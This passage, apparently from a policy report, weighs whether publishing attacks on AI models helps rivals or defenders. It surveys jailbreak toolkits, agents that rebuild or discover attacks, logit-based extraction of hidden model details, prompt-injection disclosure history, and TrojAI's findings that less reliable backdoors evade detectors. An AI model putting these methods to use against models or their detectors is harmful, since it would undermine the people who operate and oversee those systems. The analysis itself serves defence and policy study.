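The tools are public. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit released by China Telecom's AI institute. The toolkit contains 19 jailbreaking methods, 29 defences and 19 ways of judging the results, and its developers tried it on 14 models, nine of them closed. Chinese companies also sell products for testing models in this way. But the institute invented only one of the toolkit's 19 attacks, so the toolkit is good evidence that attacks spread once they are published, and weaker evidence that China would have invented them all.

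The argument fits Russia and Iran less well. Neither is among the ten countries with the most articles, so each published no more than tenth-placed Singapore's 641. They probably depend more on other countries' research, but they can read Chinese papers as easily as American ones. An American restriction would not hold them back much unless China restricted its papers too.

A restriction would also have to deal with joint work, because an American author can't keep a method from China if a co-author in Beijing helped invent it. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* found that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, but the United States is still China's largest research partner.

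### Findings that need a leading company's model

Some research, such as tests of an unreleased model, is possible only inside the company that owns the model, so the company could keep the results to itself.

Closed models still reveal some hidden details to people who use them. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), OpenAI let researchers try to extract hidden parts of its commercial models through the public interface. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), published the same month, showed how customers could learn non-public facts about a model from its outputs.

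The leak comes from the last step of the model's computation, which turns a list of internal values into a score for every token it might write next:

scores = W × h

Here h is the list of d internal values, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token. The model may have 100,000 possible tokens but only a few thousand internal values, so every list of scores it can produce is a mixture of the same d basic lists. If d were 2, a customer who had collected two different lists of scores could usually make every later list by combining them. The customer can learn d, which the company may have kept secret, by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a combination of those already collected. The same approach can detect some kinds of update to the model, which would help an attacker judge whether an old attack is out of date.

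A company can keep its more detailed findings about a model's internals secret. But a list of inputs that reliably mislead the model would be much more useful to a rival than those findings, and the company might be the only one that has it.

### Whether a paper is enough to copy an attack

Lack of hands-on training is no longer much of an obstacle to reproducing published jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent reads a paper and writes a plan, another writes the program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line. The researchers, most of them in Shanghai and Beijing, built it to keep safety tests up to date. It reproduced 30 published jailbreaks in an average of 28 minutes each. Eight had no official code, so the system worked only from the text of the paper. Papers on other techniques may still give a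 rival less than they appear to, because scientists often learn a technique by working beside someone who already uses it.

The copies worked about as well as the originals. Their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower, and the worst copy fell 16 points short. Withholding the code therefore gives little protection if the paper explains the method.

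Jailbreaks are unusually easy to copy, because many are little more than a prompt template that the paper prints in full. Copying the thermal camouflage panel from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology would take the right materials, a thermal camera and many outdoor trials. Even a faithful copy might fail against a military system, and a rival usually can't test it on one.

### How quickly others find the same attack

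Prompt injection stayed out of public view for about four months. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) states that the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, recounts that the report was still confidential when Riley Goodside demonstrated the attack in public. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, dates Goodside's post to 11 September, 131 days after the private report. Others may have found the attack during those months and told nobody, so the secret lasted at most 131 days.

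AI seems to have shortened such intervals for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, now work in public on fixes for bugs found with AI. In their experience, several researchers tend to report the same bug, "often on the same day". They still ask people to keep the exploit details private. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) lists others who seem to agree that such bugs are easy to find, including the makers of three DNS servers, which translate web addresses for computers.

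These discoveries may not be independent. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. Kroah-Hartman suspects that an AI service passes on what one user has found to others who ask similar questions. A simpler explanation is that many people run the same few models on the same public code. In either case, a foreign service using different models might take longer than a day. It would also need access to the code, which it wouldn't have for a closed military system.

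Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents can discover attacks on AI models by themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received 33 published attack methods, a program for scoring new ones, and a fixed amount of computing power. They repeatedly read earlier results, wrote a new method and tested it. Against an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for danger, the agents' best method succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best published one. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best published method even after automatic tuning. The agents had developed that method on smaller, unrelated models.

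All of these attacks needed the target model's weights, so they would mainly help a state whose adversary uses an open-weight model or whose spies have stolen a closed one. A single laboratory would also have had trouble keeping the agents' best idea secret, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 arrived at it separately, although both had started from the same published methods.

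In the attack on OpenAI's screening model, by contrast, two separate runs with Claude produced very different methods, which succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time. This also makes secrecy less effective, because hiding one method protects little if another exploits the same weakness.

The same experiments provide the best evidence that publication helps attackers. When the researchers took away the library and left the agents with one older method and internet access, the best error score rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude and from 1.06 to 6.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, so they would have achieved much less if nobody had published the library's 33 methods. It is too late to withhold those. Withholding a future paper would matter if it contained a new idea, but not if it only recombined old ones in a way that an agent now can.

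*Claudini* defends publishing attacks by arguing that "keeping them quiet only helps the attackers who would find them anyway". That holds for incremental attacks, which the paper's agents found within about a hundred experiments, but it is less certain for new ideas, which the agents seldom produced.

In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues at City University of Hong Kong and Fudan University in Shanghai had agents investigate why attacks succeed. An agent had to state why an attack should work before trying it, then check whether the explanation held. It found, for example, that a programming agent may approve six routine edits that together remove a security check. Across 18 combinations of agent, model and type of task, the system identified 117 weaknesses, some of them shared by several agents.

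When Mao and colleagues applied these findings to new tasks, with one attempt at each, they succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the best existing method. On the tests that used only planted material, which most resemble a counter-AI operation, the average was between 20 and 25 percent. Each search had taken at most 100 attempts. The attacking agents ran on American models, but Kimi K2.6's results in *Claudini* suggest a rival could do similar work with a Chinese one.

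Defenders can use the same discoveries. Mao and colleagues wrote fixes for the conditions that made the attacks possible, and on one set of tests the fixes lowered the attacks' success rate by 41 percentage points. An owner that learned of the weaknesses only after an attack could not have made such fixes beforehand.

### What a delay is worth

Secrecy can be useful even if it doesn't last. Suppose that others are equally likely to find a flaw on any given day and take m days on average. The chance that nobody finds it within t days is

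P = e^(−t/m)

If m were 131 days, as with prompt injection, the flaw would have an 80 percent chance of staying secret for 30 days but only a 6 percent chance of staying secret for a year. If m were one day, which is closer to what the Linux developers describe, the flaw would have almost no chance of staying secret for a week. One case can't establish an average, so these numbers only illustrate how much secrecy depends on the speed of discovery.

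The owner also has to use the delay to fix the flaw. OpenAI had four months' warning of prompt injection, and more than four years later developers still haven't eliminated it. A delay would be much more useful for a flaw that the owner can fix by retraining a detector or adding a filter.

In a mailing-list thread titled *Documentation*, one Linux developer objected to publishing AI-found bugs immediately. The developer argued that although anyone could find such a bug, few people may have done so, and an announcement draws everyone's attention to it. The same could be true of a weakness in a widely used language model, since a foreign intelligence service has limited staff and may never have thought to look for it.

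A short delay matters most during a war. A secret kept for a month would have covered most of the 38-day US bombing campaign in Iran. In peacetime, a rival usually has years to catch up, and the owner may have replaced the model several times before any fighting starts. A general restriction on academic papers would therefore mostly delay rivals when delay matters little. Armies can already classify weaknesses they discover in their own systems during a war.

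### What China keeps secret

Chinese researchers publish attack methods freely, but China reveals little about how its military would use them. Even the thermal camouflage study from a PLA university is public. Morris (2026) finds in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the texts explaining how the PLA plans to fight are out of date or unavailable. The PLA's main textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, long before the PLA began to plan for AI. The PLA issued new guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but hasn't released the full text.

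Access has become harder since then. *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's leading journals, appears to have withdrawn from public circulation, and foreign readers have lost access to the PLA's air force and navy newspapers. In February 2025 China banned people from posting undisclosed information online about defence technology, weapons tests, exercises and the capabilities of military units. PLA Daily and some defence-industry journals are still available, but Morris finds that the newspaper seldom gives specifics and considers the journals too technical for anyone but mathematicians and engineers. China also requires companies to report software flaws to the government, so officials learn of them early.

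None of these restrictions is specifically about counter-AI, and Morris doesn't discuss research on attacking models. China may also withhold its best attack methods, and the thousands of published articles may be the ones its censors consider harmless. Foreign researchers couldn't easily tell, because counting publications doesn't reveal unpublished methods.

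## Why does the US government publish attack tools and taxonomies?

US agencies publish attack tools mainly because the government depends on AI that others build and on outside researchers. It needs vendors, contractors and universities to test models against the same attacks and describe the results in the same terms. The government is far more secretive about its own battlefield systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying companies to attack the AI in military vehicles and drones, and the companies need DARPA's approval to publish anything they find.

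| Release | Publisher | What a reader gets | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | NIST | Definitions of attacks and defences | The March 2025 edition is the latest |
| Dioptra | NIST | Software for testing models against attacks | Free to use, and still a NIST project |
| ATLAS | MITRE | A catalogue of attack techniques and real cases | Growing, with attack code planned |
| GARD tools | DARPA | Attack and defence code, a test platform and a dataset | The code is still public |
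| TrojAI | IARPA, with NIST | Thousands of models, about half with backdoors | Finished, with a final report in January |
| SABER | DARPA | Plans and contract notices | Under way, at the Secret level |

### Names for attacks

NIST's taxonomy is probably the least useful of these releases to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of model, the stage at which the attacker interferes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. They also describe defences, but they don't supply attack code. They say they want to give later standards and practice guides a common language. Without one, two vendors could both advertise their models as "resistant to poisoning", one because it filters web text and the other because its model passed a backdoor test, and a ministry choosing between them couldn't tell that the claims meant different things.

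ATLAS is more practical. In it, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, lists the aims an attacker may have at each stage of an operation and the techniques that can achieve them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 26 defensive measures and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the number of techniques at 84 by November, after an update mostly about agents.

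MITRE also began to label each technique with the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels help a security team decide what to worry about first, and could equally save a foreign intelligence service from spending months on a method that has never worked outside a laboratory.

In May 2026 MITRE (2026) said it planned to publicly release an initial version of software that imitates attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Users will be able to choose which model to test. A security team could use the software to rehearse an attack before an enemy tries one, but an enemy could also use it to prepare. The benefit to the enemy may not last long, because attacks with fixed wording lose effectiveness quickly, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they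 tried a public injection tool.

### Software that contains attacks

Testing a defence requires attacking it, so useful test software has to include attacks. NIST's Dioptra lets a tester combine a model, a dataset and an attack, record the result, then swap one part while keeping the others the same. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* explains that NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers, but that users can adapt it to other models, such as those for speech recognition. Dioptra covers three kinds of attack: altering inputs, poisoning training data, and querying a model to learn about its data or weights.

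NIST's reason for releasing Dioptra has more to do with buying AI than with war. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* quotes NIST as saying the tool could help government agencies and smaller businesses check developers' performance claims. For instance, a small agency could run the same attack on two vendors' products instead of relying on each vendor's own tests. NCCoE, the NIST centre that built Dioptra, still gives the tool's status as "Preparing Draft" in its list of projects, *Artificial Intelligence*.

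DARPA released a larger set of tools in December 2021 through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, code for evaluating and defending models; and a dataset of adversarial patches. *Armory-library* has since packaged GARD's techniques for general machine-learning users.

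DARPA (2021) said it wanted to "jump-start" the research community and encourage stronger defences. The military had a direct interest in this because it planned to use commercial AI. MeriTalk quotes the programme's manager, Bruce Draper, comparing the field to cryptography, where researchers found that technology improves when anyone is free to attack it.

The comparison with cryptography is only partly right. Cryptographers publish a cipher, let everyone try to break it, and adopt it if it survives for years. Few machine learning defences have survived such testing so far. Open testing by Nasr and others showed that twelve defences were weak, but it didn't produce a strong one to replace them.

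Attackers can run GARD's code against a surrogate model, just as defenders can run it against their own models. This saves programming time, but it doesn't provide access to the target or make a printed pattern visible to a drone at 100 metres. The code also saves less time than it did in 2021, because AI agents can now rebuild published jailbreaks from the papers alone. Small groups with few programmers probably gained more from GARD's tools than intelligence services did.

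### Models with backdoors already in them

TrojAI went further than releasing code by giving out models that its own evaluators had sabotaged. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a worrying situation in which an organisation receives a finished model from a supplier and has to decide whether to trust it, knowing little about how the supplier trained it.

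The evaluators, led by NIST, produced 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks for detecting malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, NIST published some models for teams to study and kept others hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs. NIST ran these on the hidden models without an internet connection, then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The secrecy was meant to keep the test fair by preventing teams from tuning their detectors to the answers or having a person inspect each model by hand.

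IARPA also let outsiders enter. Reese and colleagues say this was because attackers innovate constantly, so the intelligence agencies needed ideas from researchers around the world. They admit they had hoped for more outside involvement than they got, but say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. NIST has also released models that it hadn't used in the tests, though it warns in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* that some may be poorly trained.

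### How well the detectors worked

The teams mainly used two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works much less well on larger models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. *Trigger inversion* runs the model and works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably the more successful in the competition, especially on larger models, but it needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because these models accept so many inputs and a trigger can be as vague as a topic of conversation.

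Some alarms came from models that nobody had sabotaged. A model trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker can sometimes exploit one like a real backdoor, so the owner can't simply dismiss the alarm.

A good score in one round was also a poor predictor of success in the next. Detectors built for image models often failed on language models, and many were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores don't show how good a detector is in general. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which partly supports IARPA's decision to involve many groups. Removing backdoors remained an unsolved problem, since the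 teams could weaken one but couldn't be sure it was gone.

Some of these findings would help an attacker hide a backdoor. In one language-model round, NIST used only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random sabotaged model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to 0.5.

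The test used only 12 of the less reliable models, and an earlier round on question-answering models gave a different result, with the typical detector losing less than 0.05. But if the pattern holds, an attacker might do better with a weaker backdoor. Suppose a backdoor works 40 percent of the time and the model encounters the trigger on five separate occasions. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it works at least once is

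1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

An attacker who needs only one success would lose little by making the backdoor less reliable, and the owner's detector might miss it.

Probes of a model's internal values gave more encouraging results, with an average score of 0.935 when the evaluators trained them to recognise backdoor behaviour in language models. The probes scored 0.998 when the sabotaged training data had placed the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators already knew the triggers, so a model's owner would probably get lower scores in practice.

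Publishing these results shows attackers which backdoors are harder to find, but a state that can download the detectors could learn this privately by building a backdoored model, scanning it, and changing it until it passes. The detectors are therefore more sensitive to release than the results, but they are also what a buyer most needs. A ministry that had seen only the perfect leaderboard scores might have trusted a detector that a slightly unreliable backdoor could evade.

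Reese and colleagues also used TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They write that hidden triggers aren't currently appearing in the wild. Their detectors are weakest on large language models, so the finding is better evidence about small models than about the ones in chatbots. No state or criminal group is known to have used TrojAI's models or GARD's code in an attack. Investigators would struggle to recognise such an attack, since an attacker can practise with downloaded tools on a private computer and leave no trace of them in the attack.

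### The battlefield tests are secret

The Pentagon can't learn from open tools whether an enemy could stop one of its vehicles. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for companies, states that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that most academic work left out physically feasible attacks. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs SABER, wants to build a red team that can test AI systems where soldiers will use them.

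In SABER's first exercise, the red team tries to reduce a self-driving ground vehicle's average speed across rough terrain by misleading the software that interprets its surroundings. In the next, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can use printed patterns, electronic interference or hacking, as long as the attack affects the AI. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about the target, from the full model to almost nothing, which should show how much an enemy gains from better access.

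DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, R, with a formula that counts more than the damage done:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the share of normal performance that the target keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team halves its preparation time, R rises by 20 percent to 2.4, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A 20 percent improvement is DARPA's target for the third of the four experiments in each exercise. By the same reasoning, a public tool that saves preparation time makes an attacker more effective even if it contains no new ideas.

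DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that everyone at the exercises needs at least a Secret clearance and that university researchers must submit papers for approval before publishing them. DARPA expects teams to be able to do a good amount of the research between exercises in unclassified settings, but the approval rule still applies to that work.

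The secrecy protects attacks that the US could use, as well as information about weaknesses in its own systems. DARPA says that SABER isn't interested in developing defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the target systems. It also says that ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones are "certainly within scope". DARPA expects US Cyber Command, which carries out both offensive and defensive operations, to be one of the organisations that take over the results. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* names the National Security Agency, whose AI Security Center gives public advice on protecting AI, as another partner. If the red team finds an attack that stops an American drone and would probably stop a Chinese one, these organisations have a reason to keep it secret even after the American drone is fixed.

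The contracts are public. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware, a software company, has a $4 million contract to lead development of physical attacks. DARPA's published schedule allows four months for preparation and nine for each exercise. If the schedule began with BAE's contract, the red team will attack ground vehicles until about March 2027 and drones for most of the rest of that year.

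### General methods and particular systems

In these programmes, the government mostly publishes general methods and tests of models built for research, but keeps its findings about particular military systems secret. SABER's documents follow this pattern. Bastian's public briefing identifies eight points at which an enemy could interfere with a battlefield AI system, from altering the terrain where it gathers training data to corrupting the information it receives in use. But the briefing doesn't reveal which of these points are vulnerable in a particular vehicle.

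Findings about attacks on civilian systems are public, even when they name the system. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human supervision, and identified the techniques that attacks against it most depend on. In January 2025 the body that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks hijacked it 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the best existing attack. Publication makes sense for products like these because thousands of organisations may use them and no agency could warn them all privately.

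Published and secret weaknesses are harder to keep separate when the military uses the same products, because the classified copy may share a published weakness. Secrecy would then protect only what is different about the military copy, such as its extra training, its filters and the databases it can search.

Keeping the military findings secret also has a drawback. SABER's red team might find a flaw in one drone's vision software while another manufacturer is selling the Pentagon a drone with the same flaw. That manufacturer wouldn't learn of the flaw from published papers, so DARPA would have to tell it directly, and only staff with the right clearance could receive the details. University researchers working on defences wouldn't hear about it unless DARPA approved a paper.

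Federal policy doesn't specify how much should be public. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA could run as openly as GARD or as secretly as SABER.

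## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Publication helps defenders more than attackers when the defenders can fix the flaw and their rivals probably know about it already. Both conditions often hold for leaks in the online services that companies build around their models. They hold less often for weaknesses in the models themselves, because developers usually can't remove these completely.

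### What decides the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing research does more to promote its misuse or prevent it. The paper was a response to a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back from full release in February 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who published similar models borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said attackers would build their own models anyway and defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

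Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also helps them less if they can't readily use it, since a paper may leave out so much that applying it takes years of further work. Publication helps defenders more if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem, if it brings more people to work on it, if a good fix exists, and if the fix can spread quickly. A fix to a website spreads quickly because the owner can make it in one place, whereas a faulty type of lock has to be replaced on every door that uses it.

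Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to choose the rule they would like their whole field to follow. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but Chinese and American laboratories probably can't. An American agency deciding alone still has to consider what Chinese researchers will publish.

The attackers who gain most from a paper are capable enough to apply its finding but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends the zone to less skilled attackers, and a highly original idea extends it to more skilled ones. A leading intelligence service probably gains little from a paper on a routine jailbreak, which it could find itself, but more from a paper on a new kind of attack.

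An experiment by Kurakin and colleagues fits this idea quite well, though they designed it for another purpose. They had AI agents attack Gemini 3.8 Flash by prompt injection, with or without a library of strategies that had worked before. When the attacker was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library raised its success from 9 to 27 percent of scenarios. The much more capable Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65 percent without the library and 66 percent with it. Both attackers did better when they started with nothing and recorded their own successes, with Flash reaching 39 percent and Argon 95 percent. But capable attackers can also benefit from published methods, since the agents in *Claudini* did far worse without them.

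### Why software may be a misleading example

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often improves security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing therefore makes sense once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

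Other fields don't have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and admitted that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone design a better bomb shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare much of AI research to research on flaws in locks rather than in software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

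They were writing about AI as a weapon against people and institutions, so their argument about social habits doesn't apply directly to attacks on models. The owner of a model targeted by a counter-AI operation can change it, and a company can update a hosted model for all of its customers at once, which is even easier than distributing a software patch. Finding a fix is harder. Lohn compares flaws in models to flaws in hardware, which are hard to repair, and observes that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. Attacks on models may therefore resemble the master-key problem, but for technical rather than social reasons.

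### The case against relying on secrecy

The computer security slogan "no security through obscurity" probably comes from a principle of the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a good cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a 2008 post from a research centre at Purdue University, explains that a secret design is brittle protection, because once the enemy learns it, the owner has little protection left and can't repair it. An enemy who learns the design quietly can exploit it until the owner notices.

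The post came from someone who had helped popularise the slogan and thought people were taking it too far. Secrecy makes an attacker do more work, and the probing needed to get past it may alert the owner. Many systems stay safe largely because nobody has found their flaws yet, but CERIAS considers it a mistake to expect this to last. In a comment on the post, Ed Felten added that a cipher's owner can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key, but nobody can do the same for a secret design.

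A trained model has nothing quite like a cipher's key. If an enemy learns how to fool the model, the owner can't restore its security by changing one small secret, and may have to retrain it. Secrecy is therefore even more brittle for models than for ciphers. But models also benefit less from openness, because a cipher still has its key to protect it when everybody knows its design.

Armies have traditionally favored secrecy. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains the difference between military and computer security largely by how often an attacker can try. A hidden trap works well against soldiers who meet it once, but hiding how a firewall works is less effective because hackers can probe it thousands of times with little effort. Swire concludes that disclosure in a military setting tends to help attackers more than defenders, because an army knows who its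 defenders are and can order them to make changes. The maker of a popular program, by contrast, can't warn all of its users without also warning attackers. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's CITP, restates his argument as a rule that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

By that rule, a commercial chatbot is like the firewall, and a classified targeting system is like the trap. The rule is harder to apply when the classified system contains a model closely related to the commercial one, because a rival can probe the commercial model as often as it likes.

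### A small model of the choice

Suppose that a rival already knows about a flaw with probability k. The owner fixes the flaw before the rival acts with probability r if researchers publish it, and q if they don't. After publication the rival certainly knows, so the attack succeeds whenever the owner hasn't fixed the flaw:

chance of success after publication = 1 − r

Without publication, the attack succeeds only if the rival already knew about the flaw and the owner hasn't fixed it:

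chance of success without publication = k(1 − q)

Publication therefore lowers the risk when

1 − r < k(1 − q)

The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Rival already knows (k) | Fix after publication (r) | Fix without publication (q) | Attack succeeds after publication | Attack succeeds without publication | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | Publish |
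| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | Withhold |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | Withhold |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Publish |

In the third row, the rival probably knows about the flaw already, but publication still increases the risk because it doesn't lead to a fix. If r equals q, publication can't lower the risk in this model, however well informed the rival is. People who defend publishing on the grounds that rivals already know everything must therefore also show that publication makes a fix more likely. In the fourth row, publication lowers the risk even though the rival probably didn't know about the flaw, because the owner almost always fixes it in time.

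The model has only one rival and one owner, though a paper may reach many states and criminal groups and thousands of owners. It treats k and q as unrelated, but a flaw that a rival can easily find is usually one that the owner can find too. It leaves out how much damage the attack would do, whether the rival can reach the system, and private warnings, which can make a fix more likely without telling the rival anything. It also leaves out that an owner who can't fix a flaw may still benefit from knowing about it, by keeping the AI system away from decisions where the flaw matters. Anthropic published the 250-document study partly to avoid surprising defenders, which is partly an argument of this kind.

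Nobody can measure k directly, for much the same reason that Felten couldn't calculate the odds of someone guessing a secret design. The best clue is how long other people take to find the same flaw, which has ranged from a day to several months. There is more evidence about r and q.

### How much publication speeds up software fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137 percent and estimated that immediate publication brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

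These results give a rough idea of r and q for ordinary software. Suppose that a vendor is equally likely to release a patch on any day and would take 100 days on average if nobody published the flaw. Publication multiplies the daily chance by about 2.4. Within 30 days,

q = 1 − e^(−30/100) ≈ 0.26

r = 1 − e^(−2.4 × 30/100) ≈ 0.51

Publication lowers the risk if k is above 0.49 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.66. If the rival acts after a year instead of a month, the vendor will almost certainly have released a patch either way, and k only has to be above 0.006. So publishing a fixable flaw could raise the risk if the rival may attack within weeks, but will almost certainly lower it if any attack is years away. The calculation assumes that users install the patch as soon as it appears and that a patch can remove the flaw.

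Publishing a working attack may have a worse effect than describing the flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 software flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies didn't hurry to fix the problem. The analysis covered only flaws that attackers went on to use, so it may make publication look more harmful than it usually is. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues, because a vendor can learn from a description alone that it needs to write a patch.

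### Attacks on AI services that led to fixes

In at least three cases, companies fixed a flaw in an AI service after researchers reported it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the 2024 study that extracted hidden details of commercial models from their outputs, states that the affected products had protections before the paper appeared. Its researchers also sent advance copies to companies with products that might be vulnerable but that the researchers hadn't been able to test.

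The second case would interest an intelligence service more. Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces as they write them. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to use these patterns to recognise conversations about whether money laundering is legal. They tested 28 models. For 17 of them, they estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about this topic, an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20 percent of those conversations without a false alarm. A government that monitors a network could use the same method to find out who is asking a chatbot about a particular weapon or border.

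McDonald and Bar Or began warning the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections before the paper came out, while some other companies declined or didn't reply. The protections are partial. The researchers tried padding the pieces with random data, grouping them, and adding fake ones, and each method weakened the attack without stopping it.

In the third case, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes ways to extract the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. By August 2026 its main results no longer worked because the providers had responded to the researchers' report.

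All three flaws were leaks, which a provider can often stop by changing what its service sends out, without touching the model's weights. In this way they resemble ordinary software flaws. But these cases support publication less than they seem to, because in the first two the companies acted on a private warning, before the public or any rival could read the paper. In the model's terms, this is evidence that q can be high. The prospect of publication may have encouraged the companies by giving them a deadline. The maintainers who added checks to the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison also did so after a private warning.

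Researchers can warn a vendor privately only if the vendor has a way to receive the warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in one of those vendors' products may have little choice but to publish it or keep quiet.

### Weaknesses inside the model

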